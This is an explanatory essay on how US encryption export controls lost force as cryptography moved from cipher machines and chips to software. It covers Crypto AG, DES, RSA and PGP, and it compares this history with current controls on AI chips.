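# How Cryptography's Move from Hardware to Software Ended Effective Export Control, and Whether AI Compute Could Follow

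## What export controls on encryption were for, and what makes a thing controllable

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. An export control is a law that requires a government licence to transfer goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. The United States controlled encryption exports for roughly half a century. Until late 1996, it kept most strong encryption on the munitions list, the State Department's list of arms and related items.

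Until the 1980s, strong encryption came mostly in machines and chips, which governments could license much as they licensed other arms. Then ordinary computers became able to run it as software. Copies of programs such as PGP, Phil Zimmermann's free email encryption program of 1991, crossed borders without passing through a licensing office, and by 2000 the United States had dropped most of its controls. The encryption case is worth examining because governments now apply export controls to the specialised chips that the most capable artificial intelligence depends on.

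### Encryption, keys and key length

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a review of US encryption policy, illustrates encryption with a toy cipher. The sender converts each letter to a number and adds 1, so CAB becomes DBC. The recipient subtracts 1 to recover CAB. The algorithm is to add a fixed number to every letter, and the key is that number. The example's alphabet has 31 symbols, including the space and some punctuation, so an eavesdropper who knows the algorithm has at most 30 keys to try.

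Designers assume that the eavesdropper knows the rule, or algorithm. Algorithms tend to leak and are hard to replace, while users can easily change a key, so a system's strength should depend only on the key. In modern ciphers the key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and a key of *b* bits has 2^*b* possible values. A 40-bit key has 2^40, about 1.1 trillion. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government published in 1977, has a 56-bit key. The 16 extra bits give it 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possible keys, about 72 quadrillion.

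The National Research Council recorded that in 1996 a program on a single $83,000 graphics computer could test about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, it would have taken 15 days to test every 40-bit key and about 2,700 years to test every 56-bit key.

Lengthening a key adds almost no work for the person who holds it. Each added bit doubles the work of trying every key, whereas the work of encrypting a message grows at most in proportion to the key's length. The National Research Council thought that a key as short as 168 bits might put an exhaustive search out of reach forever, however computers developed. Businesses could use shorter keys. According to IEEE's notice of the report, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) recommended at least 75 bits for data in use at the time, and at least 90 bits in new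 systems that had to protect data for the next twenty years.

These figures apply to ciphers in which both parties share one secret key. Public-key ciphers, in which a user publishes one key and keeps another secret, need much longer keys for the same strength. Key length also sets only an upper limit on security. If a program builds its 56-bit key from a password of eight lower-case letters, an attacker has to try at most 26^8 passwords, about 209 billion, which is fewer than the number of keys in a 40-bit cipher.

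### Why governments wanted foreign messages to stay readable

Governments intercept foreign communications, a practice known as signals intelligence. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) does this. Intercepted messages can reveal a great deal. During the naval arms talks after the First World War, American officials read Japan's instructions to its diplomats and learned the least that Japan would accept.

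The National Research Council explained that encryption threatens this work in two ways. Strong encryption makes individual messages unreadable, and even weak encryption, if widely used, raises the cost of finding the interesting ones. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is interesting, that intercepting a message costs *X*, and that decrypting one costs *Y*. If senders encrypt only the interesting messages, the agency knows which ones to decrypt, and each interesting message costs 1,000*X* + *Y*. If senders encrypt everything, the agency must decrypt all 1,000 messages to find the interesting one, which costs 1,000(*X* + *Y*). With illustrative prices of one cent for *X* and ten dollars for *Y*, the cost rises from $20 to $10,010.

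*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) notes that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. When encryption is rare, its presence alone marks a message as interesting. Once even a few percent of the world's traffic is encrypted, even if only with 40-bit keys, the recordings pile up faster than anyone can sort them. The NSA therefore had reason to care about how widely encryption was used as well as how strong it was.

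American law did not limit the sale or use of encryption at home. *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, a 1996 guide by two practising lawyers, Altman and McGlone, describes export controls as the NSA's only effective means of limiting what people deployed overseas. It also identifies an inherent weakness in the controls, which could not reach products that foreigners developed themselves.

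### The two control lists

The United States ran two export control systems. The State Department licensed munitions, and the Commerce Department licensed "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses, under lighter rules. Diffie and Landau explain the split by noting that trucks, clothing and copying machines are as vital to an army as to a company, and that a government that blocked all such exports would have little trade left. The Commerce Department therefore weighed the military benefit of a sale against the chance that a foreign supplier would make the sale instead. Encryption went on the munitions list because hardly anyone but governments bought it in the years after the Second World War.

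The National Research Council compared the two systems as they stood in 1996. These were the main differences for an exporter:

| | Munitions list (State Department) | Commerce controls |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Broad categories of "inherently military" items, whatever the buyer's purpose | Items that meet stated performance figures |
| Licence | Usually an individual one, with approval before export | Often a general one, with no prior approval |
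| Deadline for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high likelihood of diversion to a banned country |
| Equivalent goods on sale abroad | Officials may disregard them | Officials must consider them |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

For commercial sellers, the worst requirement was the individual licence. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a customer would allow for buying a whole computer system. The exporter also had to name the final customer, whom manufacturers selling through layers of resellers often did not know. Under the munitions rules, the State Department could refuse a licence even when refusal would achieve nothing because the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

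The State Department decided which list a product belonged on, relying almost entirely on the NSA's advice. Products for some functions, such as protecting bank transactions, qualified for the Commerce controls at any strength. Products for general-purpose secrecy were sorted by key length. Those with 40-bit keys usually passed to Commerce, and stronger ones usually did not. Diffie and Landau liken this to sorting guns by calibre, but think it worked much worse for ciphers because a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is indistinguishable from one good enough for a top-secret message. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and suspected a political compromise.

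The definition of "export" was broad. As Altman and McGlone warned, an engineer who flew abroad with a forgotten floppy disk in a coat pocket had exported the software on it. A company also exported controlled technology by sharing it with a foreign employee inside the United States, unless the employee was a permanent resident. Customs officers were unlikely to notice either act.

### What makes a thing controllable

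The National Research Council judged that encryption hardware, but not software, could be controlled on about the same basis as traditional munitions. The difference lies in five properties that border controls rely on.

To control an object's export, officials have to be able to recognise it and count it. Cipher machines are easy to recognise, and a licence can state how many may leave the country. Encryption software is harder to control because a floppy disk containing it looks like any other floppy disk, and a program sent over a telephone line doesn't pass an official.

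A thing is controllable only if it is expensive to copy. Building a second machine requires a second set of parts, but a program can be copied perfectly for almost nothing, so one copy abroad can be used to make any number of others. Enforcement therefore has to be more effective for programs than for machines. Customs officers who stop 99 of 100 smuggled machines let only one through, but if they miss one copy of a program, it can be used within a week to replace the 99 they stopped.

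A thing is easier to control if few firms make it, because officials can then know all of them. Software is harder to control on this count too, because writing it takes less capital than building a factory. New suppliers therefore appear more easily, and a single country with weak controls is enough to host a competitor.

The seller has to be someone the government can hold to account. Under the munitions rules, the American exporter had to write restrictions on use and resale into the contract, and faced criminal and civil penalties for failing to take reasonable steps to enforce them. A foreign buyer who broke the terms risked losing all further American exports. These threats work on a company with a reputation and future sales to protect, but do little to deter a stranger who gives a program away.

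Finally, the buyer must have no easy substitute. If the buyer can get an equivalent from another country or make one, refusing the sale hurts only the seller. Encryption controls were always vulnerable to substitution, since an algorithm is knowledge and can cross a border in a letter or in someone's head. But turning an algorithm into a secure product that office workers will tolerate takes further work, and many buyers who could in principle have built their own preferred to get one from an established vendor.

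A product can have some of these properties and lack others. A large American company's word processor with built-in encryption is as easy to copy as any other program, but it has an accountable seller and, for many customers, no good substitute. Export law could still effectively restrict such a product long after it could no longer do so for free software.

### Three meanings of "effective"

People who argued over whether the controls worked were often judging them against different aims. The possible aims were denial, delay and influence. Denial means that a determined user, such as a foreign army, cannot get strong encryption at all. Delay means that ordinary firms, officials and individuals go on sending readable messages for longer than they otherwise would. Influence means that the government learns how products work and can press their makers to change them.

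The National Research Council's report named delay and influence as the two primary purposes of the American controls. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign traffic would shrink in the long run. Yet the report also describes the "ultimate goal" as keeping strong encryption away from potential targets of interception, which sounds like denial. Delay helped serve that goal because many targets lacked the means to develop their own security products and used commercial ones, so slowing the spread of strong encryption in the commercial market kept their messages readable too.

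American export controls had no effect on the ciphers that major powers made for themselves, in hardware or in software. If "effective" control means denying encryption to a rival great power, then the arrival of encryption software did not end it, because the controls had never achieved it.

The value of delay depends on how many copies get abroad. With PGP in mind, the committee reasoned that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but that 20 million might. Delay is also hard to measure. In the mid-1990s few people abroad encrypted their messages, and neither did many Americans, who were free to buy any encryption they liked. Supporters of the controls counted the low use abroad as a success, while the committee attributed it to some mixture of the controls and lack of interest.

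The government gained influence through the licence application. A company that wanted a licence had to show the government what its product could do, so it had a strong incentive to design one that would be approved. This influence can outlast the other two effects, but only over products whose makers still apply.

### The question about AI

Training creates an AI model by having a computer work through large amounts of data and adjust a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Both need compute, which can mean the amount of calculation or the hardware that does it. At scale, both use AI chips, processors designed for this kind of arithmetic, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments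 can control these chips because they are detectable, excludable (whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and made through a supply chain that a few firms dominate. It contrasts them with algorithms and trained models, which people can copy and share with almost no effort, and cites the US government's failure to restrict an encryption algorithm in the 1970s as a warning.

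AI therefore has a part like the cipher machine, the chips, and a part like the cipher program, the weights. The weights are a file, and whoever has the file and enough hardware can run the model. Enough hardware still meant a lot of chips in 2024, when the same paper described training clusters of tens of thousands and gave a rough guess that one copy of a finished model might need a few dozen. Encryption stopped needing special hardware once ordinary computers were fast enough. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and how long such rules can deny, delay or influence anything depends on whether AI also stops needing special hardware.

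## Control in the period of cipher machines and encryption chips

From the end of the Second World War until the 1970s, a government that wanted strong encryption had to build or buy cipher machines. Few firms sold them. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of classified lectures for newcomers to the NSA, places most of these firms overseas, particularly in Switzerland. Their market stayed small because many governments, including the American one, had switched to machines they designed themselves. The remaining customers were also mostly governments, and Diffie and Landau describe the commercial makers as the main suppliers to countries that had no cipher industry.

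American licensing suited this trade because a munitions licence had to name the final customer. The buyer of a cipher machine was usually a foreign ministry or an army, and both the exporter and the State Department knew who it was. When a handful of American companies began competing with the Swiss around 1970, their customers were oil companies and a few other big businesses, along with certain African, Middle Eastern and South American governments.

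The United States also coordinated its controls with Japan, Australia and most of western Europe through a Cold War committee called CoCom. Neutral Switzerland did not belong, so its leading cipher machine maker was outside American export law, but the United States controlled that company by other means.

### Hagelin's machines

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born inventor who had settled in Sweden, fled to the United States in 1940 with a cipher machine he had designed. The US Army adopted it under licence as the M-209, which weighed eight pounds and needed no electricity. The operator set a letter on a dial and pushed down a crank, and the gears printed an enciphered letter on a strip of paper, which a signaller sent in Morse code. According to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a February 2020 Washington Post investigation,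 a typewriter factory in Syracuse, New York, built about 140,000 M-209s during the war. The cipher was weak, but the Germans needed hours to break a message, and by then an order about troop movements had usually lost its value.

After the war Hagelin went back to Sweden and later moved his company, Crypto AG, to Switzerland. In the early 1950s he produced a new model, the CX-52, whose gears advanced irregularly, and for a time American codebreakers could not read its messages. The Soviet, Chinese and North Korean systems were already almost impenetrable. American officials feared that every other country's messages would become unreadable too if those countries could buy good machines from Hagelin.

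The Americans had several ways to press Hagelin. He was loyal to the United States, hoped to keep selling to it, and knew it could ruin his business by dumping surplus M-209s on the market. In 1951, over dinner in Washington, he reached an agreement with William Friedman, an old friend and the leading American codebreaker. Hagelin would sell his best models only to countries that the United States approved and older, weaker machines to all others. In return, the Americans would pay him up to $700,000 in advance for lost sales.

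This arrangement was effectively an export control, since it sorted customers much as a licensing office would have. It depended on Crypto AG having few competitors, and the CIA paid to keep competition limited. Under a new agreement in 1960, the agency gave Hagelin $855,000, an annual retainer of $70,000, and additional money for marketing so that Crypto AG would win contracts ahead of newer firms.

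### Crypto AG as a source of readable messages

In the 1960s electronic circuits began to replace gears, and Hagelin needed outside help to make the change. The NSA worried that circuits would make unbreakable encryption common, but Peter Jenks, one of its analysts, saw that a circuit could be designed to seem to produce an endless stream of random characters while repeating itself at intervals short enough for the NSA's computers to detect.

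Any cipher that adds a stream of key numbers to a message has a serious flaw if the key numbers repeat. Suppose the machine turns each letter into a number and adds the next key number, and the key numbers start again after 1,000 letters. The 1st and 1,001st letters, *p* and *q*, then receive the same key number *k*. An eavesdropper who intercepts *p* + *k* and *q* + *k* can subtract one from the other to get *p* − *q*, which doesn't depend on the key. Repeating this for the letters that follow gives the difference between two stretches of ordinary language, so the eavesdropper can guess a word in one stretch and see whether it produces sensible text in the other.

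In 1967, Crypto AG introduced its first fully electronic model, the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The company then made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for everyone else. The flaws in the weakened machines could cut the time needed to break a message from months to seconds. These machines did not contain a crude back door or transmit their keys, and the NSA still had to intercept the messages.

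In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, agreed to buy the company for about $5.75 million, in equal shares. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the owners' identities, and only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's part. The BND sold its half to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA kept the business until 2018.

Over its lifetime Crypto AG sold equipment to more than 120 countries. Saudi Arabia was its biggest customer in 1981, followed by Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya, Jordan and South Korea. India, Pakistan, Argentina, Egypt and the Vatican also used its machines. At times, including in the 1980s, messages sent on Crypto machines made up roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. During Iran's war with Iraq, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent on the machines, and could read 80 to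 90 percent of Iran's traffic.

These figures come from a secret CIA history from 2004 and a German one from 2008. Both agencies were describing their own success, which is a reason for some caution, but neither government disputed that the documents were genuine.

Selling a weakened machine had an advantage over refusing a licence, because a government that trusted its machine stopped looking for another, while one that was refused might turn to another supplier or hire engineers. When Argentina became suspicious of its Crypto equipment after the Falklands War of 1982, the company sent to Buenos Aires a mathematician who was secretly working with the CIA. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and said the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying.

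The scheme depended on employees who didn't ask too many questions. In 1977 the NSA complained that Syrian diplomatic messages had suddenly become unreadable. A Crypto engineer, Peter Frutiger, had apparently repaired the weakness in Syria's machines during service visits to Damascus, and the chief executive fired him. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, later designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it could not break. The company had put it into 50 machines before managers noticed. They restored the weak algorithm for the rest of the production run and sold those 50 to banks rather than foreign governments. Such a mistake was easy to contain in hardware because the company knew how many machines had the strong algorithm and could choose who got them.

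The machines also stayed in use for a long time. By the mid-1990s the company was surviving on American money as the market moved to software, but many governments, especially in poorer countries, never got round to replacing their machines, which continued to yield intelligence.

Control over machines worked against countries that depended on a supplier, but not against the countries whose messages the United States most wanted to read. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, because they suspected its Western ties and made their own ciphers. American agencies learned about the two countries indirectly, from the messages of other governments that dealt with them. Boak told his listeners that the NSA spent tens of millions of dollars trying to discover how the Soviet Union protected its communications, and that the Soviets had published practically nothing on the subject in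 more than 30 years.

### A public cipher that agencies had to buy as hardware

By the early 1970s businesses and civilian agencies wanted encryption too, because they had begun to send valuable data between computers. In 1971 Lloyds Bank asked IBM how to secure messages from cash dispensers, and IBM developed a cipher for the purpose. Meanwhile, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which set computer standards for the federal government, was looking for a single cipher for unclassified government data. It chose a version of IBM's cipher and published it as DES.

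Johnson (1998), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a partly declassified internal NSA history, writes that the agency was divided over whether to help with the Data Encryption Standard. Supporters held that protecting American communications mattered more than reading an enemy's. Once the agency decided to help, the debate turned to limiting the damage. A single influential standard might drive out rival ciphers and leave the NSA fewer to worry about. The standard's 56-bit key was a compromise.

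The National Bureau of Standards' *Data Encryption Standard* (FIPS 46, 1977) required agencies to implement the cipher "using hardware (not software) technology". Acceptable forms included a dedicated chip, a device built from several chips, and a microprocessor that ran the cipher from read-only memory, which the user could not alter. Software on a general-purpose computer did not comply. The distinction was already narrow, because the microprocessor in a complying device also ran a stored program.

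NBS wanted devices that it could test and certify. The standard covered exports separately and did not present the hardware rule as a way to limit them. Devices that implemented DES, and technical data about them, fell under the State Department's arms regulations.

The same document then set out the entire cipher. DES takes 64 bits of a message at a time, rearranges them according to a printed table, and splits them into a left half *L* and a right half *R*. It then carries out 16 rounds of the same calculation:

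*L′* = *R*

*R′* = *L* ⊕ *f*(*R*, *K*)

The old right half becomes the new left half. The new right half is the old left half combined with a scrambled copy of the old right half. The symbol ⊕ means adding two strings of bits without carrying, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. *K* is a set of 48 bits selected from the key, and the selection is different in each round.

The function *f* scrambles the 32 bits of *R*. It repeats some of them to make 48, adds the 48 key bits, and divides the result into eight groups of six. Each group has its own table, called an S-box, which replaces the six bits with four. This leaves 32 bits, which *f* then rearranges. After the last round, DES swaps the two halves and reverses the initial rearrangement.

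Decryption uses the same procedure with the round keys in reverse order. Adding the same bits twice cancels them out, so the recipient recovers *R* as *L′* and *L* as *R′* ⊕ *f*(*L′*, *K*). A chip can rearrange the bits with crossed wires, whereas a program has to move them step by step. But an ordinary computer can perform every operation, and NBS printed every table a programmer would need.

### Why publication undid the hardware rule

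The hardware rule applied only to federal agencies, and the head of an agency could waive it after consulting NBS. Agencies needed no waiver to run DES in software for testing. NBS encouraged private organisations to adopt the standard but had no power over how they did so. A company could write its own DES program without breaking any rule, but it could not describe the program as complying with the standard.

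The program would also work with certified equipment, because DES produces the same output for a given key and message whether a chip or a program does the arithmetic. A bank using a program could exchange messages with a bank using a chip, and an eavesdropper could not tell from an encrypted message which had encrypted it. NBS had tried to specify both a calculation and the kind of machine that should perform it, but only the calculation affected whether two users could communicate.

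Export law had a similar gap. An American firm needed a licence to ship a DES chip abroad. The arms regulations also covered technical data, but Johnson notes that they generally exempted information that was published and publicly available. The government itself had published DES, and anyone could order a copy from a Commerce Department office in Virginia. An engineer in another country could use it to design a chip or write a program without importing anything that needed an American licence. The United States could still block exports of American products, but it had given foreign competitors a tested design.

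Software did not replace the chips immediately, because the computers of 1977 ran DES slowly and NBS's successor, NIST, did not allow software implementations under the standard until 1993. In the meantime, several firms sold DES chips profitably. But from 1977 the need for special hardware depended on the speed of computers, and no longer on whether anyone could keep the cipher secret.

Publishing DES also produced cipher experts outside the government, where NBS had found little expertise when it first asked for designs in 1973. Schneier's *The Legacy of DES* credits it with creating the modern academic discipline of cryptography, whose first members began by trying to break DES. In 1976 two critics of DES, Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie, published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key.

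The NSA tried to slow the spread of cryptographic knowledge. In July 1977 an employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineers' association warning that papers for a forthcoming conference might need government approval under the arms regulations. He didn't mention the NSA, but a journalist soon identified him. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then had his lawyers draft a law that would have let a government board restrict sensitive research for up to five years, with prison for those who disobeyed. Congress never seriously considered it. Inman settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send papers before publication to a review board, which asked for very few changes.

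According to Diffie and Landau, after the government failed to control research and publication, it turned to the products people used, which it could still control. Boak took much the same view from inside the NSA in 1981. He told his audience that sales of encryption equipment by American firms were "not our biggest problem" because export controls covered them. He was more concerned that academic work would teach foreign governments to protect their messages better.

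### Did the NSA expect DES to stay in hardware?

By the mid-1990s cryptographers were repeating a story that the NSA had agreed to DES believing it would exist only in hardware. According to the story, the agency did not realise that NBS would release enough detail for people to write DES programs, and would never have agreed to the standard if it had known. People at the NSA supposedly called DES one of the agency's biggest mistakes. The story is hearsay from unnamed people speaking off the record.

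The public record contradicts part of this account. The NSA can hardly have been surprised to see the algorithm in print in 1977. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, reported in 1987 that NBS had decided in 1972 to publish the algorithm as a public standard, and that NBS and NSA staff met to discuss the project early the next year. *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history by NIST, the successor to NBS, confirms that NBS planned from the start to publish the full technical specifications. NBS printed them in the government's official gazette on 17 March 1975, nearly two years before it issued the standard. The NSA was evaluating the cipher throughout, and its scientists went back and forth between the two agencies.

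The NSA had also decided to keep secret why DES's designers had made certain choices, although the instructions for running the cipher were public. According to a 1978 Senate Intelligence Committee staff report, IBM declined to share all of its design criteria and explained that the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive information that came out of the tests.

Johnson's history covers the NSA's part in DES but does not mention a misunderstanding about hardware, although officials have removed passages from the released text. It suggests that the agency grew uncomfortable with the standard's success. In 1987 the NSA proposed a replacement, but the banks had spent heavily on DES and asked the agency to leave the standard alone. Dickie George, an NSA official who helped evaluate DES in the 1970s, told an audience in 2011 that his colleagues "did not believe DES would be the answer for as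 long as it was", according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). They had therefore made no provision for lengthening the key.

A weaker version of the story is more plausible: the NSA knew that people could write DES programs but may not have expected many to use them. Boak's lectures, given four years after the standard appeared, are good evidence of how the agency viewed encryption on general-purpose computers. Such encryption had been possible since at least 1963, when the Navy programmed a shipboard computer to decrypt signals from a navigation satellite. That computer only received messages, and everyone with access to it had clearance for all its data.

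Boak thought that few other computers were so well suited to the job. On a shared or remotely accessible machine, someone might read the keys or tamper with the program. Examiners could not be sure that a large program was sound, or that a later change elsewhere in the computer would leave the encryption intact. Most commercial computers also gave off electrical signals that an eavesdropper could pick up. A dedicated cipher machine would also always encrypt more efficiently than a general-purpose computer. Boak did not rule out a future for encryption on ordinary computers, but he thought it might be one of those waves that "dissipate in the sea of time".

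## How ordinary computers became fast enough to encrypt

Boak expected that dedicated cipher machines would always encrypt more efficiently than general-purpose computers, and he was right. But ordinary computers could soon encrypt data faster than most users could send it, so those users no longer needed special hardware.

### DES in chips and in software

*Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996), a handbook for programmers, lists the speed of DES on a range of chips and computers. In 1981, AMD had a chip that encrypted 1.3 million bytes a second. The Intel 8088, the processor in IBM's first PC of the same year, encrypted 370 eight-byte blocks a second, or about 3,000 bytes, so AMD's chip was roughly 440 times faster.

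The table below converts some of Schneier's figures into bytes and adds the time each device would need for a million-byte file.

| Device | Blocks per second | Bytes per second | Time for a million bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8088, 4.7 MHz | 370 | 2,960 | 5 min 38 s |
| 80286, 6 MHz | 1,100 | 8,800 | 1 min 54 s |
| 80386, 25 MHz | 5,000 | 40,000 | 25 s |
| 80486, 66 MHz | 43,000 | 344,000 | 2.9 s |
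| HP 9000/887, 125 MHz | 196,000 | 1,568,000 | 0.6 s |
| AMD's DES chip of 1981 | 162,500 | 1,300,000 | 0.8 s |

The 80486 ran DES 116 times as fast as the 8088, although its clock was only 14 times as fast. The 8088 needed about 12,700 clock cycles for each block, and the 80486 needed about 1,500. Later processors handled more bits at once and did more in each cycle, which helps with DES because software has to move bits around step by step. Better programming may also account for some of the gain.

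A 66 MHz 80486, a good desktop processor in the early 1990s, encrypted faster than Western Digital's 1984 DES chip, which handled 230,000 bytes a second. The HP 9000/887, a much more expensive business computer, was faster than AMD's 1981 chip.

But encryption chips had improved too. By 1993 one from VLSI Technology could encrypt 200 million bytes a second, about 580 times as fast as the 80486, so the gap between the fastest chip and an ordinary PC had widened from 440-fold in 1981. Software replaced hardware without having to match the fastest chips.

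### Fast enough for the task

Most people sending encrypted data from a PC in the early 1990s used a telephone line. A modem running at 14,400 bits a second carries 1,800 bytes a second. Even an 8088 could encrypt data at that rate, using about 60 percent of its processing time, and an 80486 needed only about half of one percent. A DES chip would not have made the message arrive sooner, because both processors could already encrypt data faster than the modem could send it.

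Email was less demanding still, since the sender could encrypt a message first and transmit it later. PGP produced an encrypted file, which the user then sent with a separate program. At the 8088's DES speed, encrypting a 5,000-byte letter would take less than two seconds.

Other tasks needed more speed. A T1 line, a leased line that companies used for data, carried about 193,000 bytes a second. An 80386 was far too slow for it, and an 80486 could keep up only by spending more than half its time on encryption. A 10-megabit office network carried 1.25 million bytes a second. The DEC Alpha 4000/610, the second-fastest computer on Schneier's list, could encrypt slightly less than that even if it did nothing else.

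Some buyers of PC software also found DES too slow. Zimmermann (1991), in *PGP User's Guide*, complained that commercial encryption packages often included a second, faster cipher that the programmer had invented. The programmer usually thought it was as secure as DES, but Zimmermann usually recognised it as a variation on a weak scheme that he himself had devised in college. Cryptographers later tried to design ciphers that were fast without being less secure. Schneier and Whiting, in *Fast Software Encryption*, set out principles for designing ciphers to run well on Intel's Pentium processor.

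So ordinary computers became fast enough to encrypt different things at different times, with private letters among the first. The demands of a telephone line also grew slowly: modem speeds rose twelvefold, from about 1,200 bits a second in the early 1980s to 14,400 in the early 1990s, while the speed of DES on a PC rose more than a hundredfold. Computers could therefore become faster than encryption required, which may not happen with AI.

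The same PC that ran a spreadsheet could run DES, and people all over the world already owned one. A foreign buyer who had a PC needed only the program, which changed what export officials could usefully control.

### RSA's move from chips to software

Public-key encryption was much harder for a small computer. The best-known public-key cipher is RSA, which three MIT researchers invented in 1977 and published the next year. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, proposed that each user pick two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiply them to get *n*. The user also calculates a matching pair of numbers, *e* and *d*, publishes *e* and *n*, and keeps *d* secret. Anyone can then turn a message *M*, written as a number, into an encrypted message *C*, and only the holder of *d* can turn it back:

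*C* = *M*^*e* mod *n*

*M* = *C*^*d* mod *n*

Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. An eavesdropper who could find *p* and *q* from *n* could calculate *d*, but nobody knows a quick way to find them when the primes are large.

Rivest (1985), in *RSA Chips (Past/Present/Future)*, gives an example with small numbers. If *p* = 47 and *q* = 59, then *n* = 2,773, and *e* = 17 and *d* = 157 are a matching pair. To encrypt the message 31, a computer has to find the remainder when 31^17 is divided by 2,773. It can get there quickly by squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder each time:

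- 31^2 leaves 961
- 31^4 leaves 112
- 31^8 leaves 1,452
- 31^16 leaves 824
- 824 × 31 leaves 587, the encrypted message

That took five multiplications. Rivest recommended an *n* of 200 decimal digits, or about 664 bits. Decryption with a secret number *d* of the same length takes about 1,000 multiplications of 200-digit numbers. A microcomputer of the time had to do each one in pieces of 8 or 16 bits. The work grows with the cube of the length, so doubling the number of digits makes decryption about eight times slower.

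Rivest estimated that a microcomputer would need about two minutes to encrypt one 200-digit block, a rate of 5 bits a second. Special hardware of moderate size could do it in half a second, so he and his colleagues tried to build some. They first made a circuit board that cost $3,000 and could handle numbers only slightly longer than 300 bits. Then they designed a single chip with about 40,000 transistors, but a fault in its memory kept it from ever working reliably. Sandia, an American government laboratory, produced a working pair of chips that could encrypt a 336-bit block in 0.8 seconds.

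In 1984 Rivest expected hardware to keep improving and predicted that within about seven years an RSA circuit might take up only 1 percent of a typical chip, making encryption cheap enough for any system with sensitive data. Encryption did become cheap, but the same advances in chip-making also sped up general-purpose processors. In *The Early Days of RSA*, his Turing Award lecture from the early 2000s, Rivest recalled that decryption had taken around 30 seconds on a VAX minicomputer and 0.4 seconds on the RSA chip. Software had since become 2,000 times faster, which would cut the 30 seconds to 0.015 seconds, well below the chip's time.

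Mathematical shortcuts also reduced the work. The public number *e* can be small without making the cipher less secure, if the program pads messages with random data. Rivest calculated that choosing *e* = 3 made encryption about 300 times faster. The secret number *d* must be long, or an attacker could guess it. But the holder of *d* also knows *p* and *q*, and can do the calculation separately for each. These numbers are half as long as *n*, so each calculation takes about an eighth of the work, and the two together take a quarter.

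According to *PGP* (1995), Simson Garfinkel's book about the program, Zimmermann considered writing his own version of RSA soon after he received the MIT paper, but gave up because he thought microcomputers were too slow. Then he heard from Charlie Merritt, a programmer in Arkansas who had RSA working on a Z80, a processor even less powerful than the 8088. Merritt had no formal training in mathematics and had taught himself how to do arithmetic with 100-digit numbers on a small computer.

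A company had RSA software for ordinary PCs about five years before PGP appeared. In *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*, Garfinkel describes how Merritt visited Zimmermann in Colorado in November 1986 and spent most of a week teaching him the fast arithmetic that RSA requires. Jim Bidzos, who ran the company that sold RSA licences, was there for part of the visit and left behind a copy of MailSafe, a PC program that encrypted files with RSA. Bidzos later accused Zimmermann of taking PGP's ideas from MailSafe, while Zimmermann said he had lost the disk and never run it.

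### Using RSA only to protect a key

RSA remained too slow to encrypt a long message directly. Schneier put DES at about 100 times the speed of RSA in software and about 1,000 times in hardware. PGP avoided most of the delay by combining RSA with a faster cipher, a method now known as hybrid encryption. Zimmermann explained how it worked:

1. The sender's program makes up a random key, called a session key, for this message only.
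2. It encrypts the message with a fast cipher and the session key.
3. It encrypts the session key with the recipient's public RSA key and sends the result along with the message.
4. The recipient's program uses the secret RSA key to recover the session key, and then uses the session key to decrypt the message.

At the speeds above, a microcomputer using only RSA would need about four hours to decrypt a 10,000-byte message, because the message fills 121 blocks of 664 bits and each block takes two minutes. With a hybrid method, it would need two minutes to recover the session key, which fits in one block however long the message is, and a few seconds to decrypt the message with DES on an 8088.

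Rivest and colleagues had already suggested in 1978, before PGP existed, that people could use RSA to send a DES key and then encrypt everything else with DES. They thought this might be worthwhile if DES was faster, as they expected it to be in special hardware. On a general-purpose computer, they thought RSA might be faster, since multiplying long numbers was simpler to program than rearranging bits. Schneier's figures show that DES was in fact much faster on such computers.

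Creating an RSA key pair was slower than using one, because the program had to search for large primes. Zimmermann warned that PGP might need hours to make a large key on an old IBM PC/XT, but only seconds to make a small one on a fast processor. Users could tolerate the wait because each of them had to create a key pair only once.

The first version of PGP used a fast cipher that Zimmermann had developed from Merritt's designs, rather than DES. It ran about as fast as DES in software, but Zimmermann admitted that it had not been through a formal security review. It proved insecure, and the volunteers who produced PGP 2.0 in 1992 replaced it with IDEA, a better-known cipher. Fast computers had made strong encryption possible for an amateur programmer, but designing a good cipher was still hard.

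### NIST accepts software in 1993

The government reviewed DES in 1983 and 1988 and kept the rule that federal agencies had to run it in hardware. It dropped the rule after the third review. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (FIPS 46-2), published on 30 December 1993, allowed agencies to implement the cipher in "software, firmware, hardware, or any combination thereof". Firmware is a program stored in a chip. The revision took effect on 30 June 1994, but agencies could use it immediately.

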